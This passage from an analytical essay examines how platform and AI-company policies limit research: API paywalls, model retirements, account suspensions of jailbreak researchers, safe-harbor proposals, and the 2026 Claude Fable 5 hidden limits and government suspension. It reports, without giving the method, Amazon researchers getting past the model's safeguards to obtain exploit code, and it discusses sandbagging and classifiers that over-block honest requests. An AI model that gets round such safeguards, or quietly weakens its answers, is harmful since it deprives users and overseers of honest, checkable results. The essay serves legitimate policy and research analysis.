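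Murtfeldt and colleagues counted only Twitter studies, so they could not tell whether researchers stopped working or moved to other platforms. *A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024*, published in 2026, covers eight platforms in 59 social science and interdisciplinary journals. The reviewers searched nearly 860,000 publications, drew a sample of 5,218 papers that mentioned a platform, and used an AI model to identify those that analyzed social media data. According to Giglietto's notes on the review, such research more than tripled from 2010 to the early 2020s, then leveled off and declined between 2022 and 2024. Studies of X and Facebook accounted for the drop, while TikTok and YouTube gained.

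That pattern fits the closures, with two reservations. CrowdTangle shut in August 2024, too late to explain much of a fall in Facebook papers by the end of that year. COVID-19 was the most common topic in the sample, which again suggests that part of the decline was the end of a boom in pandemic research. Half of the studies in the review used Twitter, which only about a fifth of Americans use. Some movement to other platforms may therefore have been overdue, even if the paywall was a poor way to bring it about.

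Older papers also became harder to check. Twitter had limited the sharing of full tweets, so researchers often published only the tweets' ID numbers, and anyone checking the work retrieved the text through the API. Without affordable access, the numbers are of little use. X also now requires permission each time researchers share them with colleagues, according to Murtfeldt and colleagues. Even a team that can pay may get a different data set, because some tweets have disappeared. *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions* (Küpfer, 2024) argues that the missing tweets are not a random sample. This does most harm to studies of sensitive subjects such as hate speech.

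### The companies' reasons

Platforms began closing their APIs after it emerged in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users for political work. *To scrape or not to scrape, this is dilemma* describes how many platforms then cut back free data sharing, and notes that some researchers had also been careless about privacy. Twitter responded by vetting applicants for access and limiting how much they could download. Acampa (2025), in *A New wave of social media APIs restriction*, treats the problem since then as one of balancing research access against users' privacy, which the EU protects under its General Data Protection Regulation. Privacy is a good reason to vet researchers and control what they do with the data, but it does not explain charging $42,000 a month, since people who can pay that are not necessarily more careful with data.

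Companies also want to stop AI developers from taking their users' posts without paying. TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* (2023) linked the September 2023 scraping ban to this aim, and noted that X's new privacy policy let the company train AI on the same posts. X's developer agreement now forbids customers from using its content to train or fine-tune a "foundation or frontier model". The clause is aimed at commercial rivals, but a university team that fine-tunes a large language model to detect hate speech would probably break it too.

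Money is the simplest explanation. A former employee told Reuters that Twitter ended free academic access because it urgently needed revenue and lower costs after the takeover. Musk had paid $44 billion for the company, US advertising revenue had fallen at least 55% year on year in every month since, and the layoffs included people who worked on the research tools. Providing data to thousands of nonpaying users is expensive. But the academic price can hardly have raised much money, because nearly every researcher Reuters spoke to said they could not afford it. A free tier for vetted academics would have lost the company few sales, though it would still have had to pay people to vet them.

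### Access by law in the European Union

In the EU, large platforms no longer have full control over whether researchers can use their data. The Digital Services Act of 2022 puts special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers who are independent of commercial interests can ask these companies for data that is already public if they are studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children.

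Researchers can also get data that the public cannot see if a national regulator vets and approves them and their project. The regulator then requires the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not hold the data, or that handing it over would endanger its security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides. In July 2025, the European Commission adopted a delegated act, which supplements the law with detailed rules for this procedure. Researchers have been able to apply under it since October 29, 2025.

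Under Article 40, eligible researchers keep their claim to data even if a platform raises its prices or withdraws a product. The Commission has enforced the article. In July 2024 it provisionally found that X banned eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that its API process discouraged them or left them with "disproportionally high fees", in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for this and for breaches involving its paid verification badges and advertising archive. By then it had reached similar provisional findings against Meta and TikTok. The fine came almost three years after X introduced its paywall, far longer than most of the disrupted projects could wait.

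X's developer agreement lets researchers who get data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act use it only to study systemic risks in the EU. They may not share the data with anyone not named in their approved application, unless the Act or another law provides for it. This would normally prevent them from showing the posts to a journal reviewer. The Act also gives little help to researchers studying how Americans discuss vaccines, unless they can connect their work to a risk in the EU.

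In *Social Media Data Access in the Post-API Age*, Borra, Peeters and colleagues (2026) still describe regulated access as emerging. Few papers can have come out of the route to nonpublic data yet, because it has been open for little more than a year and regulators need time to vet applicants before a team can start its analysis.

### Codex and the replication of AI research

Article 40 covers platforms and search engines, so it would not have protected the researchers who lost access to OpenAI's Codex in March 2023. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained to write programs. OpenAI had offered it since 2021 as a free, limited beta, and researchers also used it for other work, such as testing how well step-by-step prompts helped a model solve school mathematics problems. OpenAI then announced that it would close Codex on March 23. Willison (2023) put the notice at three days and attributed this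 partly to the beta being free. Because access was free, researchers also had no paid contract on which to base a complaint.

When OpenAI withdrew Codex, it told users to switch to its GPT-3.5 models. In *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that these models were not comparable to Codex. Suppose a paper reports that prompt A beats prompt B on Codex, and a second team wants to test prompt C. Without Codex, the team has to run all three prompts on a new model. If B now beats A, it cannot tell whether the first paper was wrong or the models differ. Saved answers allow others to check the scoring, but nobody can test a new prompt on a withdrawn model. Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can keep the files.

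OpenAI partly reversed its decision within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model", and promised to keep supporting it for researchers. Other users still lost access, and the company would decide who counted as a researcher. The reversal also came too late for anyone who had already moved a project to another model. The case is good evidence of short notice and its effect on replication. Nobody has surveyed Codex users as the Coalition surveyed Twitter researchers, so the number of abandoned projects is unknown.

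Old models cost money to keep available because they occupy computers that could serve newer ones, so developers will keep retiring them. Developers now tend to say how much notice they will give. By the end of 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days before retiring a publicly released model, and Google promised at least two weeks for preview versions of its Gemini models. Sixty days is enough to rerun the experiments for a nearly finished paper, but it is often too short for peer review, where a referee may ask for another test several months after submission.

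Chatbot users can get less warning of a model's withdrawal than API customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after they protested. API customers kept access throughout. In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Researchers testing the model through the API could continue, but those studying how people talked with it in ChatGPT had about two weeks to finish.

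## Jailbreak research and the risk of losing an account

A company can stop someone from studying a model by closing that person's account, without retiring the model. People who study jailbreaks run this risk more than most researchers because they test whether a model will produce what its developer meant it to refuse. A successful test usually breaks the terms twice, since the researcher gets around a safeguard and the model then produces something the usage policy forbids. Even a failed attempt may be a violation, and a sound study needs many attempts.

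Researchers are much more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people during public-interest research, but it describes no lawsuit against anyone for jailbreaking a model. A suspended researcher may lose prepaid credits, and every other project that uses the same account stops. If the company also blocks the payment card, colleagues who share it may lose access as well.

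### The first full account of the problem

The 23 members of Longpre's team, who work in AI, security, law and related fields, drew on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. They had trouble finding out in advance what was allowed. Companies often claimed to support outside research but did not specify when red teaming was acceptable. The team emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy made exceptions for research and got no reply.

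Many researchers waited for others to publish similar work and then copied their methods, much as Penney's conformity account would predict. Some had reason to choose milder subjects, such as testing text when images would have been more striking. Others might show sensitive findings only to a few close contacts, because they did not know how much they could safely publish. There was also a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants join its researcher access programme, while people without contacts might never hear back.

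OpenAI often let policy violations pass, but it had also suspended people doing public-interest research, and outsiders could not tell why it treated cases differently. Of the seven companies whose policies the team compared, only Google and Inflection gave blocked users any reason, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often. The team describes only one case in any detail, that of Reid Southen, an artist and team member. He and the scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues write that he had no chance to appeal,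 although they list Midjourney among the companies with an appeals process.

Midjourney's terms also warned anyone whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The warning is aimed at infringers, but a tester who deliberately prompts for copyrighted characters might well fear it. Southen was studying copyright, not jailbreaks, so his case is better evidence of how a company can treat an unwelcome tester than of how often jailbreak researchers lose accounts.

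The rest of the evidence is thinner. The team withheld details of most suspensions to protect the people involved and gave no counts. It also acknowledged that its sample was skewed, because it had heard only from people who went ahead with safety research and not from those too worried to start.

The team announced the paper and an open letter in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to the post. Eight months earlier, leading AI companies had pledged at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities".

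### A legal and a technical safe harbor

The letter asked companies for two promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue or threaten good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA, and waive any terms that forbade the testing. If someone else sued them, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

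Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize these researchers' accounts. It would run an access programme with independent and timely review, let suspended users appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It could not limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

Both promises would cover any flaw in an AI system, including output that the usage policy forbids. Most safe harbors that companies already offered covered only traditional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to an account. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop testing if they came across other people's data.

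Neither promise would protect researchers from prosecution. In some countries, knowingly making a model generate certain images can be a crime, even for a test. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to provide guidelines or safe harbors for such work.

A technical safe harbor would probably be worth more to most jailbreak researchers than a legal one. As an invented example, take the earlier model with b = 10 and c = 4, and suppose a researcher sees an 18% chance of a suspension and a 0.1% chance of a lawsuit. Either would lose the researcher the paper, worth 10, plus a further loss L of 20 for the suspension or 1,000 for the lawsuit, for totals of 30 and 1,010. Without a safe harbor, the project's expected value is about −0.4. A legal safe harbor alone raises it to about 0.6, which is still less than the 3 the same researcher could get from an open-weight study. A technical safe harbor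 alone raises it to about 5. With the other numbers unchanged, the legal safe harbor would be worth more only if the lawsuit were over five times as likely.

### Flaws that affect several companies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, makes three proposals for handling flaws that researchers find in general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed testing rules. Providers would open broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbors. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw affected, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

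Without such a system, a researcher has to deal with each company separately. Under a disclosure programme that closed in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) told people who found a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organization. Finding out whether a jailbreak transfers also means testing it on every service. If each of five companies has a 10% chance of suspending a researcher, and the companies decide independently, the researcher has a 41% chance of losing at least one account.

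The 2025 proposals would reduce the paperwork and the legal risk. They would do less to prevent suspensions unless companies also adopted the technical safe harbor proposed in 2024.

### What five companies promise

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by members of the original team, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The table gives the most recent wording available for each of five companies, some of it from 2024.

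| Company | Promise not to sue | Where jailbreaks belong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024: covers security research, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | private bounty campaigns, by application; separate reporting channels |
| Anthropic | May 2026: covers good-faith research "in our sole determination" | a separate jailbreak bounty; reports by email |
| Google | 2024: none recorded for Gemini | outside its bounty for abuse of AI products |
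| Meta | 2024: covers privacy and security flaws, at its own discretion | outside its bounty |
| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | 2026: none in its reporting rules, and participation is "at your own risk" | reports by email to its safety team |

None of this wording includes a promise to leave a good-faith researcher's account open.

OpenAI came closest to what the letter asked for. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to the two kinds of model research in the table, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. But OpenAI's usage policies now forbid "unsolicited safety testing". If an academic jailbroke ChatGPT without an invitation and cited the 2024 safe harbor wording in defense, OpenAI could respond by citing the ban. OpenAI's disclosure page welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but does not repeat the safe harbor promise, and refers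 them to the bounty's page for detailed rules.

Researchers can instead work by invitation. OpenAI (2026) periodically runs private bounties on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join. It also has a network of vetted red teamers. OpenAI commissions this work and chooses who does it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. These testers should be safe from suspension for work OpenAI requested, but they do not choose the research question.

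In the May 2026 policy for its main bounty, Anthropic promises that "we will not pursue any legal action". Anthropic alone decides whether someone made a good-faith effort, although it will generally presume so if the person follows its guidelines. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email instead, so it is doubtful whether the promise covers someone who jailbreaks Claude and reports it that way. Anthropic also asks researchers not to disclose a flaw to anyone until it confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline of its own for that confirmation, although Longpre and colleagues had suggested a fixed period.

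Even specialists have judged Anthropic's openness to such reports differently. Piao and colleagues counted it among the nine companies that actively encouraged reports of AI flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) listed Anthropic's bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks. But in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) credited OpenAI, but not Anthropic, with disclosing enough about an AI bug bounty. They may have applied stricter criteria, since they were scoring disclosure and not the bounty itself.

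Even the 2024 paper is inconsistent about Google. Its text lists Google among the companies with safe harbors for security research, but its table shows none for Gemini. Meta's safe harbor for Llama 2 covered privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data, and the company reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

xAI's bounty rules, in a file that expired in June 2026, are the least generous. They include no promise about lawsuits or accounts, and they cap what a participant can recover from the company at $200.

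A researcher who loses an account can appeal, but Anthropic overturned bans in only about 1,700 of the roughly 52,000 appeals it received in the second half of 2025, or about 3%. Most of the people who appealed were presumably not researchers, and many may have deserved their bans, so these figures do not show how Anthropic treats someone who can document a study.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

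On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies running bounties on its platform can adopt. It complements the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which HackerOne introduced in 2022 for ordinary security research. HackerOne lists the 2024 proposal and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations that the new text follows.

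HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the legal half. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith researchers, even for bypassing technical protections. The company also promises not to report them, which Voatz's old policy did not. It exempts researchers from conflicting terms "on a limited basis" and, if someone else sues them, will say on request that they acted in good faith.

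The definition of good-faith AI research is broader than the Justice Department's. It covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it can include a chatbot's dangerous medical advice as well as a data leak. It also drops the word "solely", which Crocker had criticized in the department's policy and which the Gold Standard still contains. The information must still be used primarily to make the system or its users safer. Withholding findings until the company pays or copying a model to build a competing product may disqualify a researcher.

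The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, and only research reported while the programme is active. Anyone who publishes without reporting, or reports after the programme closes, appears to have no protection. The statement does not mention suspensions. A company that exempts researchers from its terms gives up the usual reason for suspending them, but an automated system that flags accounts will not identify which ones belong to researchers, and the statement provides for no appeal.

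HackerOne's guidance adds that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it may not remove protection retroactively. The text that companies adopt includes neither principle. Adopting it also does not change what a company's bounty covers, so jailbreaks may still earn nothing.

It is harder to tell who has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne named no adopters at launch. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but in May 2026 the AI safe harbor field was empty in the records of both Anthropic's new bounty and the disclosure programme it replaced. The older programme had adopted the Gold Standard. The Gold Standard field was also empty in the new bounty's record, which may only mean that Anthropic had not filled it in.

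pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated tool for finding flaws, comes closest to a count. It covered the 590 programmes that one researcher's account could see, of which 171 (29%) had the Gold Standard, but it did not count the AI safe harbor. HackerOne calls the Gold Standard "widely adopted", but even the 29% may overstate companies' enthusiasm because new programmes get it by default. Companies have to select the AI version themselves, so it will probably spread more slowly.

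People who report flaws through HackerOne can also lose their accounts there. pwnkit describes new rules from May 2026 under which misuse of AI, such as reporting invented flaws, brings a final warning, then a 12-month suspension and then a permanent ban. HackerOne also enforces each programme's own rules on automated testing. Of the 590 programmes pwnkit classified, 131 banned it, 198 discouraged or limited it, 2 explicitly allowed it and 259 did not mention it. pwnkit warns against treating the absence of a rule as permission. Its maker wants to sell automated testing, but the classification still shows how many programmes leave careful testers unsure what is allowed.

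### Whether the risk has reduced research

Jailbreak papers have kept appearing in large numbers. In one paragraph of their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues cite 20 studies of weaknesses in released models, 18 of them from 2023, and members of their team wrote several of these. Piao and colleagues examined 359 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Neither figure is a yearly count of jailbreak studies, so they cannot show a trend, but they are hard to reconcile with a general chilling effect. Researchers published this work under their own names even though the terms of the most popular services forbade much of it.

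Klyman and colleagues argue that labs with direct connections to AI companies do much of the research, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to risk losing their accounts. This is plausible, because a student without contacts can't get an account restored by emailing a friend at OpenAI, as a well-connected professor can. But Klyman and colleagues give no figures. A test would compare the share of researchers with company funding or contacts among those who publish on closed models and among those who publish on open-weight ones.

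Researchers' choice of models is better evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that most red teaming concentrated on Meta's models, such as Llama 2, and on OpenAI's. Anyone can download Llama 2 and test it without an account, so its popularity fits the earlier hypothesis that researchers switch to safer projects and still publish. OpenAI had strict terms but often did not enforce them, and researchers seem to have responded more to the enforcement than to the terms. They may also have tested OpenAI's models heavily under any rules, because the models were powerful, easy to use through an API and familiar to millions of people.

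This concentration on downloadable models leaves gaps in the research even if the total number of papers holds up. A commercial chatbot combines a model with filters and an interface, and an outsider often can't tell which of them stopped a request. Testing a downloaded model leaves out the product's filters and interface. Researchers may therefore learn a great deal about Llama's weaknesses and much less about those of a product whose maker suspends testers.

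What researchers leave out of their papers is the hardest loss to measure. A paper that tests only mild requests looks complete, because readers cannot see the severe ones the researchers decided not to try. Some of this restraint is desirable, since publishing a working jailbreak for a dangerous request would help attackers. The testimony in the 2024 paper is evidence of this kind of loss, but it predates the current policies and does not show whether researchers held back out of fear of the company or ordinary caution.

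### Who could claim a research exception

Companies' serious objection to safe harbors is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. When OpenAI launched its verified access programme for cybersecurity, it said that a request to find flaws in code may come from someone who wants to repair it or from someone who wants to break in. It also admitted that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

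Longpre and colleagues reply that their safe harbors depend on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Someone who ignores the disclosure policy or breaks the law has no protection, even if their claim to be a researcher sounded sincere. This works well for lawsuits, because a company can look at the whole record before it decides whether to sue. It works less well for account suspensions, because an attacker whose account stays open can keep collecting harmful output while the company investigates. This difference may explain why several companies have promised not to sue researchers but have made no such promise about suspending their accounts.

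The team suggested two ways to vet researchers before their work begins. AI companies could let trusted universities and nonprofits approve researchers, who would use the institution's access, and the institution would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's data. Alternatively, researchers could register a project with their names, affiliations, topics and timetable. If the company's systems flagged an account, its staff would look for a registration and could suspend an unregistered account at once. A registered researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within a set time, such as 30 days.

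Registration would greatly weaken the objection, because the criteria include affiliation with a recognized academic or research institution, so an attacker would need more than a convincing story. The same requirement would exclude some honest people, possibly including an independent artist like Southen.

Klyman and colleagues go further and argue that safety testing creates no additional risk, since foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This argument is more convincing for finding a flaw than for publishing instructions that anyone can copy. It also assumes that researchers and companies can agree on which findings are dangerous, but in 2026 Anthropic noted that there was still no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the proposals need fuller engagement with counterarguments. Klyman and colleagues report that some companies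 supported the idea of a safe harbor, but many legal teams were wary, and several companies indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

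## Claude Fable 5 and the cybersecurity safeguards of 2026

An AI company can stop a study without closing the researcher's account, by blocking particular requests or passing them to a weaker model. Developers used such safeguards much more in 2026 because their best models had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On June 9 Anthropic released one of these models in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went only to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organizations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

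### A limit that users could not see

When a request to Fable 5 touched on hacking or dangerous biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and Anthropic told the user about the switch. For requests about building frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, Anthropic said that its safeguards "will not be visible to the user". These safeguards covered work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Anthropic disclosed them in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Willison (2026) copied the paragraph to his blog the next day.

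Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well. Anthropic said it might weaken the answers by, for example, changing the prompt before the model processed it, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

That average doesn't measure the effect on the organizations concerned. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, in proportion to their number, the limit would weaken the answers to about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users and sent 1%, it would weaken about 3%. Either way, people who build and study AI models for a living were the most likely to notice.

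Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Hiding a limit also makes it harder to get around, because users don't see refusals that would tell them whether an attempt had worked.

Objections began within hours, Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about the effect on AI research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had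 described a much narrower target, but because the limit was hidden, nobody outside the company could check whether it stayed that narrow.

Anthropic apologized on June 10. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The company kept the limit but made it visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that the safeguard might mistakenly block more harmless requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic also justified the limit by saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. The article describes the earlier limit as a switch to a weaker model, which the original paragraph had ruled out.

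Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has contained the new rule since June 11, and its changelog records the replacement. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5 but calls the original approach a serious mistake. Lambert praised the quick change, but in a note added to *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, his Interconnects essay on the release, he wrote that the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

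### How a limit can distort a published result

Suppose a university group tests how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research by giving it 200 programming tasks, 80% of which it could solve without any limit on its abilities. A hidden limit cuts its success rate to 40% on 60 of the tasks. The model then solves 112 of the other 140 and 24 of the 60, and the group publishes a score of 68%. This score accurately measures what a customer gets, but readers will take it for the model's ability. A government that used it to judge how close AI was to automating AI research would get too low an estimate.

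Repeating the test would not expose the error, because another team using Fable 5 would also get about 68%. The agreement would make the figure look more reliable. Someone would need the model without the limit to find the error.

Hidden limits can also make sound work look wrong. A team might ask Fable 5 to rebuild a training method from somebody else's paper, get slightly faulty code, and find that the method brings no improvement. They could then publish a failed replication of a correct result. Researchers who study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, could mistake a model that its developer has quietly weakened for one that is sandbagging.

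In the earlier model's terms, a researcher affected by a hidden limit still publishes and gains b, and the harm falls on readers who rely on the result. The limit on Fable 5 lasted only days, so it can't have spoiled many studies. Researchers knew about it only because Anthropic disclosed it, and they would have no easy way to detect a similar limit if a company did not disclose it.

Visible limits avoid most of these problems, but researchers still have to decide what to do with blocked requests. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to an Opus model automatically and the user gets a notice. In the main API, Fable 5 returns a refusal with a category, and the developer can choose to have another model answer instead. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 70 of 100 security tasks and Opus 4.8 could solve 50, and the safeguards block 60 of the tasks, which are no harder than the rest.

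| What happens to the 60 blocked tasks | Tasks solved | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 58 of 100 | 58% |
| The researcher counts them as failures | 28 of 100 | 28% |
| The researcher leaves them out | 28 of 40 | 70% |

Two careful teams could therefore publish 58% and 28% for the same model. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the safeguards kept sending its cybersecurity tasks to that model. Lambert pointed out that the public would not necessarily get the scores in Anthropic's published benchmarks.

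### The government order of June 12

Two days after the apology, all customers lost access to the model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

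Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Such code, called a proof of concept, can help attackers, but defenders also use it to confirm that a flaw is real and that their fix works.

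Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. Katie Moussouris, the bounty adviser who had criticized DJI, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and also described them as defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

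Over the weekend, security experts protested in an open letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort. The letter had over 40 signatures by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and later nearly 150. Most of the named signers worked in industry, but Defense One (2026) also lists academics, including some from Johns Hopkins University. Poireault reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the signers asked the government to lift the order and to assess future AI risks through an "open, scientific and transparent process". They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while rival models could do the same things.

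Mozilla's experience with an earlier model supports the first half of that argument. It used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of Firefox, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. But most defenders never had access to a Mythos model, as Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, pointed out in SC World's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. He also said that the letter's statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signers of playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat.

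Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government wanted to stop Americans using the models too and chose export controls as a convenient legal tool. He compares the order with the export restrictions on encryption products, which the United States treated as munitions in the early 1990s before loosening many of the rules later in the decade. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order might instead have split research groups, with laboratories having to keep foreign students away from the model while their American colleagues went on using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls of this kind.

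The order may also have made people more reluctant to report jailbreaks. A finding that Anthropic considered minor had led to the withdrawal of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which gave companies more reason to keep such findings private and researchers more reason to worry about the consequences of reporting them. Axios reported that the administration was calling a security researcher a "radical Democrat" after Anthropic had brought the researcher in to help assess Amazon's concerns. In Penney's survey, threats aimed at respondents personally deterred them most. Nobody has measured whether this episode discouraged reporting.

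Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, by Fortune's (2026) count. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that government approval of frontier models still had no set process. Anthropic itself did not know how long the interruption would last, so researchers could not have learned this from its terms. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with transparent and fair procedures.

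### How the visible safeguards work

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities, because attackers and defenders may phrase these in similar ways. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". The margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, and a user who bypasses the classifier in a minor way will usually reach only harmless material.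 Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A hypothetical example shows how a wider margin can affect many honest users. Suppose 20 of 10,000 security requests come from attackers. With a narrow margin, a classifier stops 19 of them and blocks 5% of the honest requests, or 499. With a wide margin, it stops all 20 but blocks 20% of the honest requests, or 1,996. Stopping the last attacker therefore means refusing about 1,500 more honest requests. That may be justified if the attacker could shut down a hospital, but may not be if the same help is available from another model.

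Someone who asks Fable 5 to explain a recipe will probably never run into the safeguards' safety margin, but a person who studies software flaws works in or near it all day. The exact boundary is unpublished, and for good reason, since a precise description would help attackers. So researchers know the rule is strict but have to find out by trial whether it covers their next experiment.

Even trying a request may not show whether the safeguards allow it. TechCrunch interviewed security researchers in July 2026 and reported that the same request could get different answers on different days. Chance may explain some of this, because a model can answer the same prompt in several ways. But companies also adjust safeguards without changing the model's name. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards twice in the model's first month and, according to its page on *Claude Fable 5.2*, later reworked the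 biology safeguards to reduce false positives. Interviews cannot show which cause was responsible. Either one makes a published experiment harder to check, because a reader who gets a different result cannot tell whether the researcher made a mistake, the model varied or the company changed a classifier.

Anthropic has proposed a way to make its reaction to jailbreaks more predictable. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that would score each jailbreak on four questions:

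- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
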